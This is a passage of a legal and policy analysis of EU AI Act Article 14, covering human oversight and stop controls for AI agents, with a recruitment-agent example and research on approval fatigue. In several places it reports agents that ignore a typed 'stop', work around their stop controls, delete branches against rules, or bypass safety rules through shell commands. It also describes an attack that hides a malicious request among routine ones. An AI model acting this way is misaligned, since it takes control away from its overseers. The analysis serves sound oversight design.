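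Most personal assistants, like Yue's agent, fall outside the high-risk rules. Even when a system is high-risk, Article 2(10) exempts people who use it for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployer duties (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems.

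Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a general assistant's intended purpose if the sales material and instructions present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence in the terms of service excluding them would not help if the advertising showed the assistant sorting CVs. A company that thinks of its product as an email tool could therefore have to comply with Article 14.

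A customer can also become a provider. If the delivery company had set up an ordinary office assistant to screen drivers, it would have changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and could have taken on the provider's duties. It would then be responsible for designing the stop as well as using it. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs.

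### Exempt tasks inside a high-risk agent

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III uses from the high-risk category. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, and checks for patterns in past decisions. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal aspects such as reliability or performance at work. Recruitment systems usually profile people in some way, according to Osborne Clarke.

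The European Commission's draft guidelines list scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications among the exempt tasks. If the delivery company's agent did only these tasks, Article 14 would not apply to it. But the agent also ranks the applicants, and the Commission assesses components together as one system when their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment system into modules that each look harmless.

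The Commission extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another passage in the draft seems to go further, denying the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic one, without mentioning purpose. A third keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the examination of an individual case. The three passages are consistent only if the purpose condition applies throughout. The final text should state this condition explicitly, because otherwise a calendar tool could become high-risk simply by being connected to an agent.

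Adding a person to approve the agent's decisions does not change the classification either. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. In one of the Commission's examples, recruiters can review and override a tool's ranking of candidates, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

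The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt it by the end of the year. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), found no formal timetable, but it wrote before the Commission extended the consultation from June to July.

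According to the draft, separate guidelines will also cover the requirements for high-risk systems. They would be the natural place to explain Article 14, but they do not seem to have appeared either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports two related developments from November: a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that certain deployers must carry out, and a discussion in the Act's Advisory Forum about whether to take up AI agents.

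### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The recruitment agent falls under the earlier date.

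*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws to avoid overlapping rules. The requirements for AI in a robot arm, for example, will therefore come mainly through machinery law instead of directly from Article 14.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, based on the original timetable, but the postponement may have moved it. Few agents are likely to stay exempt for long, because their providers often replace the model or add tools, and either change might count as significant.

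### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows no amendments to the Article. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. If the recruitment agent emails applicants at night, its design must let people oversee it then.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Losing an inbox would not normally be such a risk, but rejecting applicants because they took time off to raise children could be, because it may breach their right to equal treatment.

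Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a stop button in Slack is a built-in measure, and an instruction to have a recruiter on duty whenever the agent makes phone calls is a measure for the deployer.

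Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | For the recruiter, this could mean |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing that the agent rejects everyone with a gap in their work history |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Remembering that a precise score can still be wrong |
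| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 62 is a rank or a probability |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Putting a rejected applicant back on the list |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it | Halting the rejections |

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for systems used in policing, migration, border control or asylum. No other paragraph of the Article sets a number of people, and this one covers acting on a match, so it does not require two people to agree before stopping a system.

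### Overriding an output and stopping the system

Points (d) and (e) require different controls. Point (d) covers particular outputs and situations, which roughly corresponds to rejecting one of the agent's proposed actions or handling one person's application manually. Point (e) covers the operation of the whole system. A provider that offers an approval screen for each applicant's rejection partly meets point (d), but the recruiter still cannot halt the agent.

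The word "reverse" in point (d) is difficult to apply to an agent. The Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. If a system only recommends candidates, the recruiter can reverse a bad output by changing the list. Once the recruitment agent has emailed a rejection, the recruiter can reverse the decision but not the email, and the applicant may already have accepted another job.

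Point (d) can plausibly be read as requiring that the overseer be able to change the decision and put the change into effect, for example by inviting the applicant after all, even if the rejection email cannot be recalled. Holding rejection emails for a few hours would give the recruiter time to reverse decisions before any applicant receives one. This is a design recommendation, since the Article does not require a delay.

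Only point (e) of the Article mentions stopping. It requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system halt "in a safe state".

The word "or" probably means that the overseer can choose between intervening and stopping the system, because paragraph 4 lists things that people must be able to do. A recruiter who could adjust the agent's search criteria but not halt it would not have that choice. However, the wording is loose enough for a provider to argue that it may choose which of the two to offer.

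A "similar procedure" could be a recognised phrase in a chat, a key press during a phone call or a command in a terminal. The wording does rule out some designs, at least on an ordinary understanding of "interrupt", such as one that passes a typed "stop" to the model as conversation. This seems to have happened to Yue. The overseer's "stop" is then only a request, which the model may not follow.

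The requirement to "come to a halt" specifies a result but not how quickly it must happen. A recruitment agent with the cancellation fault that Khan found could confirm a stop and then send another rejection. Such an agent would not seem to have come to a halt, even if its status display showed that it had.

The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it means. For the recruitment agent, it might mean that no call has been cut off mid-conversation and the record shows who has received which message. The Article also does not mention pausing.

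### "As appropriate and proportionate"

Under paragraph 4, overseers must have five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", including the ability to stop the system. The Article therefore does not require the same controls for every high-risk system.

Paragraph 4 gives no test of proportionality, but the three factors in paragraph 3 are a reasonable guide. A program that ranks CVs only when a recruiter opens it poses a risk to applicants but has little autonomy. Closing the program may be enough of a stop, because nothing happens until the recruiter acts on the ranking. The delivery company's agent ranks the same applicants but also contacts hundreds of people without waiting for anyone, so its autonomy calls for a stronger stop.

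Proportionality can therefore raise the standard as well as lower it. A provider that uses it to justify a weak stop should be able to show that the remaining risk is small. Expense alone is a poor argument, especially since the Act already allows for cases where built-in measures are not technically feasible. Khan's effect gate results also make it harder to claim that nobody can build a reliable stop.

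### The duties around the stop

Article 14 requires that someone be able to stop the system, but it does not oblige anyone to do so. Other articles impose some duties to act, such as to stop using a system or withdraw it.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures. For the recruitment agent, the instructions should state which work the Slack button halts and which it leaves running. A recruiter who wrongly believes the button also ends phone calls is unlikely to look for another way to end them.

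Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The records must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk and help the deployer monitor its operation. The Article does not expressly list stop orders, but the records would probably need to include an order to halt and any action after it, since these show whether the control worked.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the delivery company gives the recruiter a stop button but requires a manager's permission to use it, the recruiter arguably lacks the necessary authority.

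Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The delivery company must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 14 does not require the company to give applicants a stop control, or the agent to obey an applicant who replies "STOP" on WhatsApp, because paragraph 4 concerns only the people assigned to oversight. The applicant may have rights under other laws, and a well-designed agent would respect the request.

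The deployer also has the strongest duty to stop. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

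Article 20 places a similar duty on the provider. If the provider has reason to think that its system does not conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. An Article 14 stop may last a few minutes and affect one employer, whereas a recall affects every customer.

One fault could trigger all of these duties. The recruiter notices that the agent is rejecting people with gaps in their work history and stops it. The delivery company examines the log, concludes that the ranking may discriminate and suspends the agent everywhere. The software company finds the same fault in other customers' results and disables the ranking until it has a fix.

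### The missing standard

A provider would normally look to a European standard for the details. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard (one the EU has recognised in its Official Journal), the Act presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. For a stop control, such a standard could specify how to test a halt or what the overseer's screen must show.

No harmonised standard on human oversight is available yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, but it covers quality management in organisations that provide AI. The others were still in development.

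The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until an oversight standard exists, each provider must decide for itself what point (e) means and be ready to defend that decision. Following ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard for machines, would not give the provider of a recruitment agent a presumption of conformity.

### Whether stopping one channel is enough

Suppose the recruiter notices the fault at 10:00, when the agent has sent 90 of 400 planned rejections. The recruiter clicks the stop button in Slack, and the agent stops replying in the thread. But the software company has connected the button only to the Slack conversation, so by noon the agent has emailed the other 310 people and phoned twelve applicants who had not answered on WhatsApp.

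Article 14 does not mention channels, so whether this stop complies is a matter of interpretation. No court has had to decide the question, because the rules do not apply yet.

The argument for a system-wide stop rests first on the phrase "effectively overseen" in paragraph 1. Oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. The risk here is wrongful rejections, and stopping the agent only on Slack does not prevent them. Point (e) also refers to interrupting "the system" and bringing it to a halt, not to interrupting an interface or a conversation. In ordinary language, an agent that is still sending emails and making calls has not halted.

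The draft guidelines lend this argument limited support. If the European Commission treats the ranking and contacting components as one system when deciding whether the agent is high-risk, it would be odd to treat them as separate systems when the recruiter tries to stop the agent. However, the Commission's principle concerns classification, and the draft leaves the interpretation of Article 14 to later guidance.

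The deployer also has a duty to suspend a risky system, which the delivery company can hardly do without a way to halt the agent's emails and calls. That duty alone does not establish that one button must stop everything, because the company could suspend the agent more slowly, for instance by closing the agent's email and phone accounts.

The narrower reading relies on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of the agent's work presents little risk, such as reminding people of interviews they have agreed to. Halting the reminders could cause applicants to miss their interviews, which would harm the people oversight is meant to protect. On this reading, a provider may limit the stop to the risky work. The provider can also point out that paragraph 3 allows measures that the deployer carries out, and that a "similar procedure" might have two steps, such as clicking a button in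 Slack and then switching off calls in a separate phone console.

These are good reasons for leaving out some kinds of work, but not for leaving out work just because it runs through another channel. A wrongful rejection does the same harm by email as by phone. The provider in the example connected the button to one conversation and left the rest of the agent running, without weighing the risk of letting the emails continue. A stop like that would probably fail on either reading.

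| What the Slack button does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ends only the Slack conversation | Does not comply | The rejections continue, so oversight is not effective |
| Ends everything except calls, which the recruiter must stop in a phone console | Uncertain | Depends on how quickly the recruiter can do it and how clearly the instructions explain it |
| Ends ranking, rejections and new contacts, but sends reminders of agreed interviews | Complies on the narrower reading | The remaining work has little risk, and ending it could do harm |
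| Ends all new work and hands any live call to a person | Complies on both readings, if it works reliably | The whole system halts, and nobody is cut off in mid-call |

These assessments are also interpretations, and a market surveillance authority might disagree. For a provider designing an agent now, the last design is legally safest and needs the least explanation to a worried recruiter.

Even under the system-wide reading, Article 14 does not require a stop control on every channel the agent uses. It requires that the overseer be able to halt the system, and this recruiter works in Slack. If the instructions expect the recruiter to supervise calls while away from a computer, effective oversight would require a control that works from a phone. Otherwise, offering stops on several channels is a design recommendation.

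### How closely someone must watch

A similar disagreement concerns how detailed oversight should be. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on an EU-hosted forum, argues that oversight of an agent has to cover each consequential action. Reading, exporting and deleting data might each be harmless, but an agent with permission to do all three could combine them to steal the data. Approving the agent's model before deployment would not reveal this. Sirkkavaara therefore wants the system to allow each consequential action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and to record the reason.

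Another forum user, Remy Wehrung, objected on grounds of proportionality. Wehrung argued that banks do not review every keystroke of every employee, and that an agent that needed permission for each action would lose much of its usefulness. Wehrung also thought the more basic question was why anyone had given the agent all three permissions together. Sirkkavaara replied that banks automatically score every transaction and send only a small fraction to people.

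The two positions are closer than they seem, because software can check every action without a person reading every check. But Sirkkavaara, who promotes a tool of this kind, claims more than the Article supports. Article 14 does not mention individual actions, and it governs the system's design, although the post presents it as a checklist for deployers. Still, the recruiter cannot interrupt the rejections in time without some way of seeing them as they happen, and a summary at the end of the month would come too late.

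### What legal scholars find missing

Perez argues that the literature on human oversight studies people's roles in automated decisions without treating the stop itself as something the law has to design. In Perez's view, that design would settle who has authority to stop a system, what evidence justifies a stop and how someone can review the decision afterwards. The literature Perez cites includes Lena Enqvist's article on the Act's human oversight rules, subtitled *What, When and by Whom?* (2023) and published before the Act became law, and Melanie Fink's later commentary on Article 14.

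Perez criticizes stop provisions, including Article 14, for rarely specifying who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, how to deal with a system that resists, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

The Act partly specifies who may stop a system. The deployer must choose overseers and give them authority, so in the recruitment example the recruiter may stop the agent. But the deployer is free to organise its own staff, and the Act does not specify what happens if a manager disagrees and restarts the agent.

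The deployer must suspend use of the system once it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk. That threshold applies to the company's use of the product, and it gives the recruiter little guidance at 10:00, with three suspicious rejections on the screen and no proof of discrimination. The earlier calculation about false stops suggests halting the agent on slight evidence, since a short delay does the applicants little harm, but the Act does not require this.

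For agents, the most serious of these gaps is that Article 14 does not define the safe state. A general law could hardly list a safe state for every tool, and any such list would soon be out of date. But it could require each provider to define the safe state for its own system, test that a stop reaches it and describe it to the deployer. Article 14 implies part of this, because a provider cannot show that its system halts in a safe state without deciding what that state is. The forthcoming standard or guidelines could clarify whether the provider must also write down its definition and test it against work already in progress.

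Article 14 does not separately address agents that resist being stopped. An agent that worked around its stop button would fail point (e), but the Article does not require the stop to be independent of the agent. A provider could therefore try to comply through training alone, with no enforcement outside the model.

Accountability is also divided. If the recruiter's button does not work, the provider may have breached its design duty. If the button works but the recruiter is untrained or has too many agents to watch, the deployer may have breached Article 26. The hardest case is when the button works and the recruiter has the required training and authority, but the rejections still go out because the recruiter does not notice them. The Act requires the system to enable effective human oversight, but this does not guarantee that a person will act in time.

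## When human oversight is effective

Under Article 14, whether oversight is "effective" depends on what people manage to do while the system is running. The similar terms "meaningful" human involvement and "meaningful human control" come from other debates and set different tests.

### Effective oversight, meaningful involvement and meaningful control

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities (2018) require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a company can't avoid the restriction by just having an employee click "confirm".

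Data protection law adds a test of whether a human was meaningfully involved in each decision, and the person affected can invoke it. Suppose the recruiter approves the recruitment agent's 400 rejections in ten minutes, or one every 1.5 seconds. That is hardly meaningful involvement, and each rejected applicant could argue that the software decided alone. Oversight of the system might still be effective if the recruiter halts the agent promptly whenever the rejections go wrong. A recruiter who reads one application carefully is meaningfully involved in that decision but may have no way to stop the other 399.

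"Meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 argued that people must control individual attacks. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it. The system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and at least one of those people must understand the system and be answerable for what it does. A soldier who pulls the trigger whenever a screen turns red fails the second condition. An agent that reliably pauses where its owner would want it to could satisfy the first even while the owner is asleep. The conditions also address who can fairly be held responsible for the outcome, which a working stop button does not settle.

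### Six conditions for stopping an agent in time

A person can stop an agent before it does serious harm only if they can see what it is doing, understand it, have time to react, have a working control, have the authority to use that control and are willing to use it. This working list is not a legal test. Every condition is necessary, so small weaknesses add up. If each one held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold at once only 74% of the time.

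To oversee an agent effectively, people need to see what it is doing and what their controls cover. The recruiter works in Slack, where the thread shows only "processing applications", while the rejections go out by email. The recruiter would recognise the fault at once and stop the agent, but the thread doesn't show it. In 17 of the 30 episodes that Yan reconstructed, a control existed, but the user couldn't see its scope or the part of the agent that enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, and the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files with shell commands instead, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

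**Understanding.** A coding agent asks for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The user can see the request, has plenty of time to consider it, and can refuse it. But the command runs whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 of which involved uninformative approval prompts.

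Human oversight is effective only if the person has enough time to intervene. Suppose an agent sends 400 rejections in 40 seconds. A recruiter spots a wrong one, understands what it means and presses a working stop button after 45 seconds, but all the rejections have already been sent.

Human oversight depends on the control working. A developer wrote rules forbidding Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault. Yan found only three episodes like this one, in which an enforced control failed even though the person understood it correctly.

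Human oversight is more effective when the person who notices a problem has the authority to pause the agent. Suppose a hotel's agent is moving guests' bookings to the wrong dates. The night receptionist sees this and knows how to pause the agent, but only the revenue manager is allowed to, and the manager isn't answering the phone. The receptionist follows the rule, so the agent keeps changing bookings.

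Oversight also depends on whether the overseer is willing to stop the agent. For example, a recruiter might let a suspicious batch of messages go out because their employer judges them by how many posts they fill each week, and because a colleague who paused the agent over a false alarm had to explain the delay to management. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that workplaces penalise the very person the Act expects to override the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who do not benefit from the output they approve.

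### The escalator at Davis station

The fatal escalator accident at Davis station in Somerville in February 2026 shows that people may not use a stop button even when it is marked, nearby and open to anyone to press. Riders passed the button beside the trapped man for more than twenty minutes. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before somebody called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

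The riders had access to the button, the authority to use it and enough time. Perez notes that two of them pulled at the man briefly before moving on, so they were willing to help, but neither used the button. Perhaps they did not grasp how much danger he was in, or perhaps the button never came to mind. A person must be willing to help and must also think of the control as something they, in particular, should use now.

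Human oversight may work better when a specific person is responsible for acting. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) reports that a person with a pushcart fell backwards on an escalator at Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, and the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. The manager was responsible for the station, whereas each rider in Somerville could assume that somebody else would act.

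In the other incident, the second accident at Davis station, in July, a fellow rider pressed the button (Elevator World, 2026). By then the fatal accident had been in the news for months, and the fire department in neighbouring Cambridge was advising riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator (City of Cambridge, *Escalator Safety*, 2026). The rider's prompt response fits the idea that people use a control more readily if they have thought about it beforehand, though one case can't prove that the publicity or advice worked.

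Office staff who share an agent are in a similar position to the riders. If ten people in a Slack channel can pause it, each may expect another to do so. Making one person on each shift responsible for pausing the agent avoids relying on a volunteer, and leaving the button open to everyone means others can still use it.

### How much an agent does before it halts

The time to stop an agent is the sum of four delays:

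*T* = time to notice + time to reach a channel + time to deliver the order + time to halt running work

If the agent produces *r* effects per second and halts *T* seconds after a fault begins, it produces about *r* × *T* effects in that time. Suppose the recruitment agent sends one rejection every five seconds, and a fault makes a quarter of the rejections wrong. The recruiter takes ten minutes to notice and one minute to open Slack and find the button. The stop order takes five seconds to arrive, and the work takes another fifteen to halt. *T* is then 680 seconds, in which the agent sends 136 rejections, 34 of them wrong.

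The table compares three improvements. In the last two rows, the recruiter must approve every rejection before it goes out, and stops the agent after catching the first wrong one. If the recruiter catches each wrong rejection with probability *q*, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong ones go out before the recruiter stops the agent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Design | Rejections sent before the halt | Wrong ones among them | Cost |
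|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 136 | 34 | None |
| Faster button, reached in 10 seconds | 126 | about 32 | Very little |
| Rate limit of one rejection a minute | 11 | about 3 | All 400 take 6 hours 40 minutes instead of 33 minutes |
| Prior approval, recruiter catches 9 in 10 | 3 | 0.1 | About 67 minutes of reviewing, at 10 seconds each |
| Prior approval, recruiter catches 1 in 10 | 39 | 9 | The same |

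The faster button helps little because noticing takes 88% of the time. Keeping the old button but adding an alert that let the recruiter notice within one minute would cut *T* to 140 seconds and the wrong rejections to seven. At Davis station, too, nearly all the delay came before anyone acted.

Prior approval is the best design if the recruiter is attentive, but the rate limit is better if not. This assumes that under a rate limit the recruiter notices the problem after a fixed time, for instance by checking the log periodically. If the recruiter needs to see 120 rejections before the pattern becomes obvious, slowing the agent down also delays the discovery, and the agent would send 121 rejections instead of 136. A rate limit therefore works best with regular checks or an alert.

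Perez makes a similar point about trains. No rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep that distance safe. A provider that has measured *T* can limit the agent's rate in the same way. If the employer can tolerate at most 20 rejections after a fault begins, and *T* is 680 seconds, the agent should send no more than one rejection every 34 seconds.

Data from real use suggest that people watching an agent often have little time to react. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so more than half of turns would end before someone who needs a minute to notice and respond could intervene. The longest turns are hard to oversee for a different reason, which is that they require close attention for a long time. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September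 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Even with time to react, people tend to miss errors when a machine seems to be handling the work. In a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people who watched the instruments unaided responded correctly to 97% of the test events. People with an automated aid responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to report, although they had the same instruments.

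People also follow wrong advice, and experience only partly protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

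Neither experiment involved an agent asking for permission to act. With agents, the better-documented problem is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automatic check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same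 commands.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic presented the results to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers' own files were not at risk. The testers who reached fifty prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous one early. But a person three times as likely as these testers to catch a dangerous command would still miss most of them. In the recruitment example, a recruiter with a 17% chance of catching each wrong rejection would let about five through, on average, before stopping the agent, and one with a 5% chance would let 19 through.

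Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone shows little about how well users oversee the agent, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. It is more informative that users reject 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. One likely reason is that a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user still has a view on how to do the job.

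Some users turn off approvals altogether. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A harness that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore allow actions that users had approved only because they were tired.

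Asking a human to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests and then becomes less reliable with each further one. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred everything to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation cannot establish where a real person's limit lies. In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious request among 50 routine ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it referred 26%.

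Reducing the number of requests creates a different problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The better a machine works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires, though much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' self-reports. But the opportunities for practice are shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than under the previous default.

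### Approving, watching or restricting

Requiring a person to approve every action is the only arrangement in which someone considers each effect before it happens. It is probably right for an agent that takes five actions a day, but it becomes unreliable for the busy agents that most need oversight, because reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate.

Another position is that people should let the agent work, watch it and intervene when necessary. Anthropic found that users move in this direction as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in more than 40%. Over a similar period, the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it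 matters.

This reading is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also couldn't count the times someone should have interrupted but didn't. It covers one company's product, used mainly for programming, where people can often reverse mistakes. Watching is a weaker safeguard when an agent sends emails or money, because the effects may be final before the watcher reacts.

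A third position is to limit beforehand what the agent can do. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automatic check is better than constant approvals but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such a restriction works even when everyone is tired or asleep, but someone has to foresee which access is dangerous and give up the work that needs it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace and still did more than anyone had asked.

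The three approaches suit different actions, and it is most useful to group those actions by how hard they are to reverse. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement from the EU's chief scientific advisors and its ethics group, similarly recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Under its recommendations, lower-risk deployments may progress faster.

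For most agents, this means removing access they do not need, requiring approval for irreversible actions, and letting people watch the rest. The number of approvals could be manageable. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes a thousand calls a day would need eight approvals. That estimate came from a model that judged calls one at a time, and people may disagree about which actions need approval. Turan had 125 actions labelled by three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk. One labelled 87 of them safe and another only 45.

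The recruitment agent is a harder case because its main job is sending emails, which can't be undone. Asking for approval 400 times would wear the recruiter out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions for review, and the users' readiness to reject plans also supports this approach. A recruiter who saw "400 rejections, including 100 of the 104 applicants with a gap in their work history" could spot a fault that no single email would show. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers some evidence that a few well-placed checks need not slow people down. In an experiment with 48 participants, confirming at intermediate points instead of only at the end cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The main results cover speed and preference, so they don't show how many harmful actions such checks would catch.

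Software can also do some of the reviewing, as Claude Code's automatic check does. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic warned that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The check is better used to reduce the number of requests that reach a person than to replace the person where a mistake can't be undone.

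A simpler automatic control would pause the recruitment agent after every 20 rejections until the recruiter has looked at them. The agent could then send at most 20 rejections after a fault began, however long the recruiter was away. But if the recruiter clicks "continue" without looking, the number sent would again depend on how long the recruiter takes to notice the fault.

### Whether the overseer is there to take the blame

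If overseers often miss errors, requiring an overseer may do little except provide someone to blame. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. According to Perez's summary of the review, the policies legitimise these systems by relying on human checks that people can't perform. Elish and Hwang called a person who absorbs responsibility without having control a "liability sponge". Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that designers have an incentive to keep a person in the loop even if that person has no effective way to act.

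The objection is right about many arrangements. A recruiter who has to approve 400 rejections in ten minutes, and is then disciplined for the wrong ones, takes the blame for a workload that somebody else set. Adding "the recruiter must exercise care" to the procedure would only make it easier to blame the recruiter afterwards.

Human oversight can work, since people do stop agents when the conditions are right. When a condition is missing, investigators should assign responsibility to whoever could have supplied it. This recommendation does not address who is liable under the AI Act. An investigation could work through the conditions as follows.

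| What failed | Who could usually have prevented it | What an investigator should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The provider, which designs the display | What was on the overseer's screen at the time |
| Understanding | The provider for the wording, the deployer for training | Whether other overseers understood the same screen |
| Time | The provider and deployer, which set the agent's speed and the overseer's workload | The measured time to stop and the number of agents per overseer |
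| Working control | The provider | Actions in the log after the stop |
| Authority | The deployer | Written rules, and what happened to people who used the stop before |
| Willingness | The deployer for incentives, the overseer for the rest | Targets, bonuses and earlier false alarms |

The overseer is mainly responsible only when the other five conditions held and the employer had given them no reason to hesitate. Even then, a lapse of attention after several hours of approvals results more from the shift than from the person.

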